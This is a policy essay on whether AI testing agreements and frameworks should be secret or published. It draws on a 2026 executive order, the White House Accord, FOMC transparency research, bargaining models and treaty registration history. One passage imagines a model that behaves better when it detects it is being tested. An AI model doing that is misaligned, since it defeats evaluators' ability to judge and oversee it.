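Executive Order 14409, which set up early access to frontier models in June 2026, is a useful test because the government published the order but withheld the framework that puts it into practice. The order allows access for up to 30 days, subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property protection, use and nondisclosure. These requirements seem meant to protect the developer's model while officials hold it. The order leaves the details, including what counts as appropriate, to the framework, and as Axios points out, it doesn't require anyone to publish the framework.

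The order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States in court. So if an agency kept a model for 45 days, or an official passed on details of how it works, the developer could not sue under the order, although it might have a claim under trade-secret law.

The developer's promise looks easier to believe than the government's. According to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed in its lawsuit over the framework, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau gave Anthropic ninety minutes on 12 June to comply with a directive, and access to two of Anthropic's models stopped worldwide as a result. The bureau lifted all the controls on 30 June. This is a plaintiff's account, but Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, also reports that the government effectively took the models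 off the market. A government that can do this has a very large *L* available without publishing anything, so officials have good grounds to believe a developer's private promises. The developer has weaker grounds to believe the officials, because its main sanction is to leave a voluntary scheme, which may look unwise after June.

With power this lopsided, a developer might also agree to things that the framework doesn't ask for, and nobody outside could tell. The simple condition misses this risk. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) makes a related argument, that officials now decide who may launch a model and who may use it, without oversight from Congress or the public.

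Few people have read the framework. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft before the August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through it with a wider group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Forlini's sources say various smaller companies attended, but Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, writes that the administration generally excluded smaller and open-source developers from its conversations.

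Even the companies in the room may not have a copy. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that officials didn't let them scan or photograph the document, so they are more or less relying on memory. If two companies remember a clause differently, they can't look it up. This weakens the case for secret reassurance, which depends on the counterpart at least knowing the terms. One source said the government defined a covered model by telling companies they would know when they were building one, which is so vague that it would be hard to accuse anyone of breaking the rule.

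### Requests for the text

On 9 September, two advocacy groups, the Center for Democracy and Technology and Americans for Responsible Innovation, led a letter asking the president to release the framework (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Its 28 signatories range from Public Citizen to the conservative group Americans for Prosperity. They accept that the government may have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions, but they ask for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They also argue that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies, and that Congress needs to see it before legislating on the same subject. In August, senators had asked for an unclassified account of the process and standards for restricting advanced models, with a classified annex if necessary (*Senate AI Model Access Letter*,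 2026).

These requests are modest because the order classifies the benchmarking process, which is the sensitive part, but not the framework. Publishing the scheme's structure wouldn't reveal to a hostile state which cyber tasks the National Security Agency uses to test models. In early August, the administration didn't seem to be relying on classification either. A White House official told Axios that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the government would broadcast them to everyone.

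By the end of October the government had taken a different position in court. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a post on a little-known blog that links to the government's letter, reports that on 30 October the agencies refused to release any of the 30 records they had found. One is a seven-page document dated 31 July, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government invoked Exemptions 1 and 5, which cover classified and internal records, and Exemption 3, which covers information that another statute protects from release. It also said it couldn't reasonably separate out any part of the records for release.

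Some of these claims are hard to reconcile with the earlier statements. Officials may have classified all or part of the text after August, or the official who spoke to Axios may have been imprecise. The government also needs to explain why it calls the document internal after presenting it to a room full of companies. A judge may reject some of these claims, but the government can lose on some exemptions and still win on another, so a weak argument under Exemption 5 doesn't mean the text will be released soon.

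*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that the framework was still unreleased on 13 October. It seems not to have been released since, and no full copy appears to have leaked. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* mentions that parts of it have reached the press. The most specific detail is probably Axios's report that the final version has no process for companies to report incidents to the public. Knowing about such an omission is useful, but it doesn't help an outsider judge whether anyone is keeping the promises the framework does contain.

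OpenAI's Astra model shows how little outsiders can conclude about a confidential review. In early September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had submitted Astra for review and called the process "productive", according to CBS News. It may well have been, but readers can't tell whether officials had the model for 30 days or three, whether the framework called for more, or what the review found. Neither side has to publish the results or confirm that a company took part.

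The government's interests are mixed as well. It wants to find dangerous cyber capabilities before an adversary does, but it also wants American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones. CBS News reports that the president called off an earlier signing of the order because he didn't want to slow innovation. When the desire to stay ahead is stronger, officials have less reason to punish a developer that cuts a review short. Punishment would then be left to outsiders, who wouldn't recognise the breach without the text, so their *p* is close to zero, well below the 0.3 in the example.

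### The Accord and its dates

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, by contrast, is public but unenforceable. Its signatories agreed to controls that monitor models in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity and keep them out of systems they shouldn't access. According to Crowell & Moring, each company will also have an internal team to check that the controls work, along with an external auditor and a board committee. The document is also called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

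In *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, Sanger (2026) reports that the president said of the arrangement that the companies are "really going to be policing each other". Rivals have the expertise and a commercial motive to spot each other's failures. But they also share an interest in avoiding regulation, and a company that accuses a competitor invites scrutiny of its own record. Sanger also quotes Ben Buchanan, who helped write the similar pledge that companies made to the Biden White House in 2023. Buchanan says the people who wrote it knew at the time that voluntary pledges wouldn't be enough.

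At the meeting on 3 December, the administration and the companies set dates for some of this, according to CNA. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards and "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

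Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. If a company announces nothing by 31 December, everyone will know, so for that promise *p* is close to 1. Hiring an auditor is nearly as visible if the company names the firm. A board committee can meet without outsiders hearing about it, and a company that only aimed to hold a meeting in January hasn't strictly broken its word if it holds it in March. The minimum standards are the hardest to judge, because a company can meet the deadline with weak ones. The dates therefore make it easy to see whether the companies did something, but not whether the controls would have stopped a model from breaking into another company's systems, which matters more.

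An auditor could help when the government itself gains from a breach, as in the example. Sanger adds that the companies agreed to embed outside experts who could blow the whistle, which he considers an advance on the 2023 pledge. But each company hires its own auditor, and no date has been announced for publishing what the auditors find. If an auditor reports only to the board, the board is more likely to detect a breach, but the public's chance of detecting one stays about the same.

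The penalty is uncertain too. The Accord creates no legal duty, so the immediate consequence of a breach is embarrassment, though there may also be an indirect penalty. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and has brought cases against companies that broke their published privacy policies. A lawyer could try the same argument with a published safety promise. This would be harder, because the Accord doesn't address consumers and its wording is general, but the argument isn't available at all for a promise that consumers have never seen.

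### What outsiders did with a public text

The 2023 pledge shows how people can check a commitment once its text is public. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* announced the pledge that July with seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Others joined later, bringing the total to sixteen. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring rubric and looked for public evidence that each company had done what the rubric described.

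OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, while the average across all companies was a little over half. Companies scored worst on the promise to protect model weights (the numerical files that contain a trained model) from theft. The average there was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

The researchers scored what companies had disclosed, so a company that protected its weights well could still get a zero if it published little about its security. Some of the differences between companies' scores may therefore reflect how much they publish. The pledge was also worded so loosely that the researchers had to decide for themselves what counted as keeping it, and another team might have decided differently. Still, anyone who disagrees with a score can check the commitment, the rubric and the evidence, and dispute a particular point. The researchers didn't need access to the companies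 or a confidential source to do the scoring.

At the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and AI companies to work together on testing new models before release. The following April, Politico reported in *Rishi Sunak promised to make AI safe. Big Tech's not playing ball* (2024) that most of the leading developers had not given what was then the UK's AI Safety Institute access to their models before launch. Google DeepMind had come closest to doing so. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before deployment was a nice idea but very difficult to implement.

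It isn't clear that each company had promised to hand over every new model before release, though Politico's report gave the impression that the companies were breaking a promise, and their critics have repeated this since. The document that the British government published after the summit session was a statement by the chair, not a contract signed by the companies, and it described in general terms what governments and companies would do about testing. If there were firmer assurances, the parties gave them in private. A company could say that it had only agreed to explore the idea, while the government could let people believe it had secured much more, and outsiders had no text that would settle which was right.

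The comparison is imperfect because the American pledge covered eight broad subjects and left companies plenty of room, while pre-release testing is a single demanding request that affects launch dates. Companies might have resisted testing just as much if a signed text had been published online. But the lack of a published text clearly shifted the dispute from how companies behaved to what anyone had agreed to. This protects both sides, because the developer doesn't look as if it broke a promise and the government doesn't have to admit that it oversold the deal.

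Britain and the United States later tested unreleased models jointly. The embarrassing press coverage may have helped, or the British institute may have needed time to hire staff and build a secure way to test. Either way, outsiders can't tell whether the developers were keeping their 2023 promise or had made a new one.

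## How publicity changes negotiation and candour

A published text would have helped settle what the developers promised Britain in 2023. But if the companies had known that the text would be public, they might have promised less, or nothing. The case for confidentiality rests on four premises:

1. Developers speak candidly about the flaws in their models only when the conversation stays private.
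2. The text of an agreement can reveal what a model can do or how the government tests it.
3. Developers or governments would refuse to sign some agreements if they had to publish them.
4. Exposing breaches can weaken a norm, because it shows everyone how often others break it.

The hypothetical testing agreement, with its 30 days of access before release, produces at least three kinds of record: the terms, the negotiating record (offers, drafts and emails) and the test results. A good reason to withhold the drafts may not justify withholding the 30-day clause, because its premises may be false of the clause.

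### Candour in a closed room

Suppose a developer's engineers find, a week before a government test, that their new model behaves better when it can tell it is being tested. Telling the testers privately would let them look for the problem, but if everything the engineers say will be published online, the company's lawyers may tell them to answer questions without volunteering anything.

The objection is that confidentiality may not make a developer candid if it fears the government more than the public. After the directive that took two of Anthropic's models offline in June 2026, a company has reason to be careful about what it tells officials, even in private. Testers with access to the model can also find some flaws without relying on anyone's candour.

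No one seems to have measured how publicity affects what developers tell testers. The best evidence on candour comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, the US Federal Reserve body that sets interest rates. In 1993 its chair, Alan Greenspan, told a congressional committee that discussion would suffer if members had to worry about half-formed ideas becoming public. He feared that the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

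Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. Members knew this but believed staff later erased the tapes. Staff did record over them but kept typed transcripts, and most members learned this only in October 1993, while a congressman was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and later did the same for new ones. Researchers therefore have nearly complete records of the same committee from before and after its members began to expect publication. The change also came from outside pressure rather than a wish to improve the discussion.

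Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used this change to test whether publicity discourages disagreement. They looked at what members said as well as how they voted, which matters because the votes are usually close to unanimous. Members became less likely to voice disagreement with the chair after 1993. This fits Greenspan's warning, but comparing averages before and after one date can't rule out other causes. The economy also changed, and members may have had less to disagree about.

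Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) tried to deal with this problem in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*. They analysed 149 meetings from 1987 to 2006, containing 46,502 contributions and about 5.5 million words. They used software to group the words into topics, then measured which topics each member covered and how widely they ranged. They then compared how less and more experienced members changed after 1993. Both groups faced the same economy, but newer members had more of a reputation to build, so publicity should have affected them more.

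Publicity affected the two parts of the meeting differently. In the discussion of the economy, for which members prepare for weeks, the newer members used more numbers and covered more topics than before, relative to their colleagues. The researchers read this as *discipline*, meaning that people work harder when others can judge them. In the discussion of interest rate policy, which is more improvised and which the chair opens by stating his own view, the newer members interjected less, covered fewer topics and used less dissenting language, which looks like *conformity*.

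Hansen and colleagues compared the two effects by measuring how much each member's choice of topics influenced what other members discussed later. Newer members became more influential after 1993, especially over Greenspan, which suggests they brought more useful information. On this measure, discipline was at least as strong as conformity. But influence over topics is an indirect measure, and it doesn't show whether the committee set better interest rates.

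People could also have moved their frank conversations elsewhere. Greenspan used to visit the Washington-based governors individually before meetings, and no transcript covers those visits. When the researchers looked only at the regional bank presidents, who worked in other cities, the results were stronger, so private visits probably don't explain them.

The Fed transcripts are a good match for records of a meeting in which government testers argue about whether a model is dangerous. They are a fair match for notes of a negotiation, although negotiators are on opposing sides and committee members are not. They are a poor match for a signed agreement, which doesn't record people thinking aloud. Lawyers have checked each sentence of it, and the other party has already read it. The Fed studies therefore give little support for withholding the terms of agreements.

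They also show that delaying publication does not fully protect candour, since committee members changed how they spoke even though nobody outside would read their words for five years. Delay protects commercial secrets better. Five years after a test, most of the secrets in it would be worthless because the developer would have replaced the model several times.

### When seeing more makes an expert do worse

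It is intuitive that publicity makes people work harder, but why it also makes them conform needs more explanation. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, models this. An expert makes a decision on behalf of a principal. Neither knows how able the expert is, and the expert wants to look able. The principal might observe only the *consequence* (whether the decision turned out right), or also the *action* (what the expert decided).

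Prat's abstract worked example can be applied, with the same numbers, to a government tester who has to call a model either dangerous or safe. The two are equally likely, and half of all testers are skilled. An unskilled tester's private judgement is no better than a coin toss. A skilled tester always recognises a dangerous model but recognises a safe one only half the time.

Suppose first that the public sees only whether the tester was right, perhaps because an auditor publishes a yearly score. The tester looks most skilled by being right as often as possible, so she reports what she really thinks. Skilled testers are right three times in four and unskilled ones half the time, so the average accuracy is 5/8.

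Now suppose the public sees the verdict too. If testers were still reporting honestly, the public would work out the chance that a particular tester is skilled as follows:

| Tester's verdict | If the model is in fact dangerous | If the model is in fact safe |
|---|---|---|
| "Dangerous" | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| "Safe" | 0 | 1/2 |

A tester never looks worse for calling the model dangerous than for calling it safe, and sometimes looks much better. So even a tester who privately thinks the model is safe has a reason to call it dangerous. Once every tester does this, the verdicts carry no information. Testers are right only half the time instead of 5/8 of the time, and the public can no longer tell which of them are skilled. The public would have been better off committing in advance not to see the verdicts.

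This depends on the skilled tester being good at recognising only one kind of model. If she also recognised safe models at least three times in four, and the other numbers stayed the same, testers would still report honestly. Publishing the verdicts would then help, because it would show more clearly who was skilled. Prat's model doesn't justify secrecy for expert judgement in general, because hiding the verdict is worthwhile in it only when one verdict is much better evidence of ability than the other.

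Publishing an expert's actions is safer the more easily the public can see their consequences, because an expert who expects people to find out that she was wrong has less reason to give the fashionable answer. Prat infers that a decision should generally stay private until its consequences are visible. Sweden, which has the oldest freedom of information law, follows a similar rule by giving citizens no right to information about a decision until the government has carried it out.

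Applying this to a real testing agreement takes some judgement. The terms reveal almost nothing about the testers' ability, because the same terms apply whoever does the testing. Accepting the 30-day clause was arguably an action by a negotiator, who might prefer a conventional clause to a better but unusual one if outsiders will read it. However, several officials usually have to approve a signed text, so the text seldom reflects one expert's private judgement.

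The negotiating record is much closer to what Prat means by an action. It shows what each official proposed and what she thought the other side would accept.

Test results include both consequences and actions. A model's score on a fixed test is mainly a consequence of how the developer built it, so publishing the score shouldn't push testers towards conformity. A recommendation to delay the release is a tester's action, and its consequence may never become visible, because if the developer fixes the flaw, nobody learns what harm it would have done. On this reasoning, the government could publish scores fairly soon but should wait longer to publish what individual testers advised.

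### Bargaining in front of an audience

In *Open-door or closed-door?* (Stasavage, 2004), a representative bargains for constituents who can't be sure she shares their aims and who know less than she does about what the other side will accept. If they can watch the bargaining, she has a reason to posture, taking a harder line than she thinks wise in order to look loyal.

In a made-up example, an American official is negotiating for early access to a developer's models. For the public, 60 days of access would be worth 10 units and 30 days would be worth 7. She has learned privately that the developer will accept 30 days but has a 70 percent chance of walking out if she insists on 60. Insisting on 60 is therefore worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 units on average, while asking for 30 guarantees 7, so a loyal official should ask for 30.

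However, some officials hope to work for the developer later, and they would ask for 30 days whatever they knew. If the public watches the talks but doesn't know what a loyal official knows, she looks just like one of them when she asks for 30. Asking for 60 sets her apart. If looking loyal is worth more to her than the 4 units the public loses, she asks for 60, and the talks will probably collapse. If the talks are private, the public sees only that the two sides agreed on 30 days. It can't tell whether she opened with 60 and came down, so asking for 30 does less damage to her reputation.

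Secrecy has a drawback in this example too, because it protects the official who really was hoping for a job. How much secrecy helps therefore depends on how far the public can already trust its negotiators.

Closed-door bargaining of this kind doesn't require a secret agreement. *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, by Fingleton and Raith, models bargainers who want to look skilled. The people they represent see the final outcome in both versions of the model, but see the bargaining itself in only one. Less skilled negotiators bargain more aggressively when the bargaining is visible. The paper's title alters President Woodrow Wilson's 1918 call for "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at". The models support Wilson's demand for published agreements, but not his demand for public talks.

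Negotiating in public doesn't always hurt the side whose constituents are watching, though. In the model from *Open- versus closed-door negotiations*, constituents who can see the offers can also end the talks after a rejection. This makes the other party more reluctant to reject an offer, so the representative can demand more. A government might gain this advantage if Congress were ready to stop a negotiation that was going badly. Congress has no routine way to stop talks over a voluntary testing agreement, so the posturing model probably fits better for now.

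When talks are opened to the public, negotiators can continue them in private. *Negotiating with your mouth full* examines three decades of ministers' meetings in the Council of the European Union, up to 2019, with particular attention to informal breaks. It argues that as formal sessions become public, negotiators have reason to move sensitive matters to informal settings. Officials negotiating an AI agreement could do the same by telephone. Opening the record might then produce tidy minutes but less knowledge of how the negotiations were conducted.

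### Would the parties still sign?

The models of bargaining mostly concern access to the talks. Premise 3 is the stronger claim that some agreements would fail if the finished text had to be public, and it is the most direct argument for keeping terms secret.

Publicity does sometimes end a secret agreement. Carnegie and Carson (2018), in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, mention a secret deal of 1975 in which Brazil agreed to cancel an order from Germany for plants that reprocess nuclear fuel, in return for arms and security guarantees from the United States. The American press learned of the deal, and Brazil withdrew from it. But Brazil had negotiated on the assumption that nobody would find out. If both governments had expected publication from the start, they might have written something that Brazil could defend at home, or they might have given up, and one case is not enough to determine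 which.

The evidence for AI is mixed. Developers have signed the published British memoranda and the White House Accord, but these contain few demanding commitments. A company might well sign a public statement of cooperation and still refuse to promise publicly to hand over an unreleased model with its safeguards removed. Yet NIST announced in May 2026 that developers frequently hand over such models, so the agreements can't depend on keeping the practice secret.

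A refusal to sign in public may also be a sign that the agreement would harm others. Governments often settle trade disputes at the World Trade Organization in private consultations, and *Measuring the Cost of Privacy* argues that the privacy lets them strike deals that disadvantage other countries. Similarly, a large AI developer and an agency could agree on release conditions that smaller rivals can't meet. If the parties would drop such a clause if they had to publish it, the loss of the agreement, or at least of the clause, counts in favour of publication.

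A developer's decision also depends on its alternatives. If one agency offers secrecy and another doesn't, the developer can choose the first. If every agency has to publish, the developer must choose between a public agreement and none, and some companies that now ask for secrecy would probably still sign. Nobody has offered American developers that choice, so any estimate of how many would refuse is a guess.

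### What the text gives away

Premise 2 is about third parties. Voters might prefer not to know a military secret because a hostile state would learn it too. Prat distinguishes this reason for secrecy from the danger of distorting an expert's judgement.

A testing agreement could contain such information. A list of the weapons-related skills that testers look for would help someone train a model to hide those skills. A clause on handling a model that can break into power grids would suggest that the developer has or expects to have such a model. Even the 30-day clause lets a rival estimate when a model will be released, if the rival also knows when testing began.

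The usual answer is to remove the dangerous passages and publish the rest. The parties can make this easier by putting test methods and technical detail in an annex from the start. Delaying publication can also help. Prat describes a similar dispute over investment funds, whose managers feared that competitors would copy their trades if they had to disclose their holdings more often. The US securities regulator proposed more frequent disclosure with a time lag, usually sixty days, which it judged long enough to prevent copying.

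The people who decide what is dangerous have other reasons for wanting secrecy. In October 2026, the government refused to release any part of 30 records on the early-access framework. That refusal may rest on a real security problem in every record, but it would look much the same if only a few records had one. Premise 2 is strong for particular passages, and strongest for results that describe an unfixed flaw. As a reason to withhold a whole agreement, it needs more proof than an outsider can usually get.

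### When exposing a breach weakens the rule

Carnegie and Carson argue that exposing a breach can weaken the rule, contrary to what most advocates of disclosure assume. In what they call the *pessimism mechanism*, people who learn that many others break a rule may conclude that breaking it brings little disgrace. In the *threat mechanism*, those who learn of a breach that endangers them may break the rule to protect themselves. For example, a country might tolerate a rumour about its neighbour's nuclear weapons but start its own programme once the weapons are confirmed.

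In their model, an enforcer knows of a violation that others can't see. The enforcer exposes it if exposure would make the violator stop. It also exposes the violation if the violator won't stop but others are unlikely to follow, because hiding it is risky. Concealment makes sense only when the violator won't stop and exposure would lead others to break the rule too.

Carnegie and Carson compared this prediction with American decisions about 13 foreign nuclear programmes, drawing heavily on declassified documents. The United States tried to conceal five of the programmes: Israel's, India's, Pakistan's, South Africa's and, before 1990, Iraq's. In all five cases, American officials doubted that the foreign government would give up its programme and feared that others would react. In a 1969 memorandum about Israel, National Security Adviser Henry Kissinger wrote that "public knowledge is almost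 as dangerous as possession itself". All 13 cases fit the model, although Carnegie and Carson accept that there are other explanations for the Pakistani case.

This is good evidence of what American officials believed, but much weaker evidence that they were right, because the study doesn't measure how many countries would have sought weapons if the United States had published what it knew. The study also counts a programme as publicised if Washington told only other governments about it, so some "publicised" programmes would still be secret from the public.

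Carnegie and Carson raise the main objection to their own argument. If everyone knows that the enforcer sometimes hides violations, no one can take reassurance from its silence, and countries may arm against programmes that don't exist. International nuclear inspectors gained stronger powers after the 1991 Gulf War revealed how far Iraq's nuclear programme had advanced. Carnegie and Carson think it plausible that the earlier concealment was part of the reason.

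Both mechanisms could operate among AI developers. If CAISI revealed that most companies hand over their models late, a company that had been handing its models over on time might stop trying to. A company that learned its rival had launched early by skipping a test might skip its own. Carnegie and Carson suggest that new norms may be the most fragile, and pre-release testing is very new.

But the American government has far more power over an American developer than it had over Israel. South Korea, which depended on American trade and protection, may be a closer comparison. In the mid-1970s the United States quietly consulted countries that might supply South Korea's nuclear programme, let officials leak the story to newspapers and threatened to withhold loans. South Korea suspended the programme in 1976. Under the model, exposing a breach is better when the government can make the developer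 correct it. Concealment is easier to justify when officials don't want to use their power, for example because they fear falling behind China. But they may then be protecting themselves more than they are protecting the norm.

The argument also assumes that people know the rule. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was public, and the United States hid only the fact that particular countries were breaking the norm. If a 30-day testing clause is secret, a breach can't discourage other developers, but they also can't feel any pressure to match the clause. Premise 4 can therefore justify a delay in reporting some breaches, but it gives almost no reason to hide the clause itself.

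### Which records each premise protects

| Premise | Terms | Negotiating record | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candour needs privacy | Weak | Strong | Strong for testers' advice, weaker for scores |
| The text reveals secrets | Strong for some passages | Strong for some passages | Strong for methods and unfixed flaws |
| Parties would refuse to sign | Possible, but little tested | Strong while talks continue | Possible if the developer demands control over publication |
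| Exposure weakens the norm | Very weak | Very weak | Possible for breaches that the government can't reverse |

Only premises 2 and 3 give much support to keeping terms secret. Premise 2 supports removing passages. Premise 3 could in principle support withholding a whole text, but it needs evidence that this developer would have walked away, and a developer that wants secrecy will naturally say it would.

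The email about "major" models is harder to classify. It looks like part of the negotiating record, but it also determines which models the developer must hand over, which makes it a term of the agreement. Publishing every such message would probably lead officials to discuss these matters by phone instead. The parties could record the agreed meaning in a short signed note and publish that, while keeping the messages in which they argued about it private.

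## What treaty registration has achieved

For more than a century, states have tried to end secret agreements by promising to register their treaties with an international body. This is the longest-running attempt to use registration against secrecy, so it offers some evidence about whether registration changes the parties' behavior.

### The secret treaties of 1917

When the Bolsheviks took power in Russia in November 1917, they found the old government's secret treaties in the foreign ministry. Leon Trotsky, the new head of foreign affairs, published them, and the *Manchester Guardian* soon printed translations. Britain and France had promised Constantinople to Russia and Austrian territory to Italy. They had also agreed to divide much of the Ottoman Empire's Arab land between themselves, while Britain was encouraging Arab leaders to expect independence.

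President Wilson then called for open covenants in January 1918. According to *Substance of Secret Agreements and the Role of Government Lawyers*, states later agreed to register new treaties partly because of what the secret ones contained. But exposure had a mixed effect on the promises in those secret treaties. Britain and France still divided the Arab lands, with some changes to the plan. Italy received less than its allies had promised, partly because Wilson opposed its claims. Russia received nothing, but it had left the war.

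### Two sanctions

Article 18 of the Covenant of the League of Nations, in force from 1920, required members to register every new treaty with the League's secretariat, which then had to publish it. Under the same article, no treaty was binding until a party had registered it.

Article 102 of the UN Charter (1945) kept the duties to register and publish but weakened the sanction. An unregistered treaty remains binding, but a party to it may not invoke it before any UN organ, including the Security Council and the International Court of Justice.

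Suppose one state secretly promises to defend another, and neither registers the treaty. Read literally, Article 18 would let the first state break its promise and cite the missing registration as its excuse. The second state could prevent this by registering the treaty itself, but that would make the treaty public. Under Article 102, the first state must still help. The second can't rely on the treaty before the International Court of Justice, but it can suspend its own duties in response to a breach, or sue in a court outside the UN system if one has jurisdiction.

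The League's sanction was formally harsher, but it hurt the state relying on the promise more than the state that wanted to escape it. The UN's sanction only prevents the parties from invoking the agreement before UN organs, which matters little to governments that never meant to mention it in public.

The International Court dealt with registration in *Qatar v. Bahrain*. In December 1990, the foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia signed the minutes of a meeting about a territorial dispute. Qatar registered the minutes with the UN in June 1991, over Bahrain's objection, and sued the following month. Bahrain replied that the minutes were only a record of talks, and that Qatar's delay in registering them suggested Qatar had thought so too.

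In 1994 the Court ruled that the minutes were a binding international agreement. It added that registering an agreement late, or not at all, does not affect its validity. Because Qatar had registered the minutes before suing, the Court did not have to decide whether Qatar could have relied on an unregistered text. Qatar's timing also suggests that, in practice, Article 102 gives a state a reason to register an agreement it expects to use in court, but very little reason to register one it wants to hide.

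### Secret agreements that came after

League and UN members continued to make secret agreements. In 1920, France and Belgium registered letters confirming that they had reached a military agreement, but kept its terms secret. In 1939, the Soviet Union, then a League member, published a non-aggression treaty with Germany but hid the protocol that divided eastern Europe between them. In 1956, Britain, France and Israel secretly planned an invasion of Egypt at Sèvres, and the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, tried to have every copy of the plan destroyed. None of the three governments would have wanted to cite the plan before the UN, so the rule against citing unregistered treaties there was unlikely to deter them.

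Donaldson's *The Survival of the Secret Treaty* (2017) uses foreign ministry archives to trace how secret treaties persisted, even in liberal democracies, which challenges the assumption that treaty-making has become steadily more open.

Estimating how many treaties go unregistered worldwide is difficult because it requires a separate list of all the treaties states have signed. The evidence is better for military alliances, which historians have studied closely.

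### Why secret alliances became rare

Between 1870 and 1916, more than 80 percent of alliance ties were partly or completely covert, according to *Secrecy among Friends* (Kuo 2020). The Triple Alliance of Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy, for example, was partly covert because other governments soon knew it existed but didn't have the full text. Hidden alliances are rare outside that period.

Kuo's dates don't fit well with the idea that registration caused the decline in hidden alliances. Such alliances were also rare before 1870, when states had no general duty to register treaties. Most states therefore made their alliances public without a rule requiring it, and the puzzle is why they stopped doing so for about half a century.

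Kuo argues that secrecy spread through networks of allies. If a state has a secret alliance with one country and then makes a public one with another, the first ally may conclude that it now matters less. The state therefore has a reason to keep its other alliances secret too. On this theory, registration could still have helped a little, because no ally would have reason to feel slighted if every state had to publish its alliances at once. However, the theory doesn't establish that registration had this effect.

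*The logic of secret alliances* (Bils and Smith, 2025) uses a model to explain why secret alliances had almost vanished by the Cold War. With the world split into two blocs, states were less uncertain about who would side with whom. Nuclear weapons also made alliances more valuable as deterrents, and an alliance can't deter an enemy that doesn't know about it. This explanation is more convincing for the Cold War than for the 1920s, when there were neither two blocs nor nuclear weapons.

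Some of the decline may also be an illusion, since researchers can only count the secret alliances that later came to light. Registration probably wasn't the main cause of any real decline. The sanction for failing to register was weak, hidden alliances had been rare without registration, and there are other plausible explanations. A stronger test would compare League members with states that had no duty to register, such as the United States.

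These findings apply only partly to AI agreements. Like a deterrent alliance, a promise to test AI models must be known to have its intended effect, which in this case is to reassure the public. Developers and governments therefore have their own reasons to announce the promise, but those aren't reasons to disclose the exceptions in the agreement's text.

### Agreements that are not treaties

States can legally avoid registration by making an agreement non-binding, because Article 102 covers only treaties and international agreements that are binding under international law. The 35 states that signed the Helsinki Final Act on European security in 1975 stated in the text that it was not eligible for registration. They published it anyway, but states can use the same legal form for agreements they want to keep confidential.

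Governments can conclude non-binding agreements quickly and usually end them at once, and a breach brings no legal sanction, as Hollis (2026) points out in *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice*. The growth of these agreements therefore does not prove that governments are avoiding disclosure. But a disclosure duty that covers only binding agreements gives officials one more reason to prefer non-binding ones, and American law had this gap for fifty years.

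### Reporting to Congress

In 1969 a Senate subcommittee began investigating American military commitments abroad. It discovered base and military assistance agreements that the government had made without telling Congress. Congress responded with the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972, which required the secretary of state to send Congress the text of every binding international agreement, except treaties submitted to the Senate, within 60 days of its taking effect. If the president thought that disclosure would harm national security, the text could go to only two committees, under an injunction of secrecy (Congressional Research Service, 2023).

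The Act was therefore mainly a register for legislators. A separate and much looser law governed what the public could read.

For decades, nobody outside government could check how well either duty worked. To do so, Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith sued for the cover memos that the State Department sends to Congress with each agreement. They obtained 5,689 memos covering January 1989 to January 2017 and, in *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements* (2020), compared them with the agreements in three databases.

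Only 31 percent of the memos matched an agreement in the government's main public database. A private database, built largely by a law librarian named Igor Kavass, matched 83 percent. State Department lawyers told the researchers they considered the private collection more reliable than their own. Another 605 memos described unclassified agreements whose text was in none of the databases. For nearly 300 of these, the memo appears to have been the first public sign that the agreement existed.

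Reporting to Congress was also incomplete. The researchers found 2,361 agreements in the databases that had no matching memo, out of 8,050 agreements in total. Some of these did not need one. In a random sample of 92 agreements without a memo, 20 percent were treaties that had gone to the Senate, 9 percent were non-binding and 2 percent only implemented another agreement. Perhaps another 20 percent were too minor to report, though the researchers had little confidence in that figure. They concluded that the government should have reported well over a thousand of the rest.

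Poor filing may explain many of the missing memos. For example, the researchers received no memo for the 2014 security agreement that kept nearly 10,000 American troops in Afghanistan, and a government lawyer later told them it had been misfiled. Defence agreements were less likely than average to lack a memo (17 percent lacked one, compared with 45 percent of finance, trade and investment agreements). The pattern looks more like disorganisation than a plan to hide sensitive agreements, although the data exclude classified ones.

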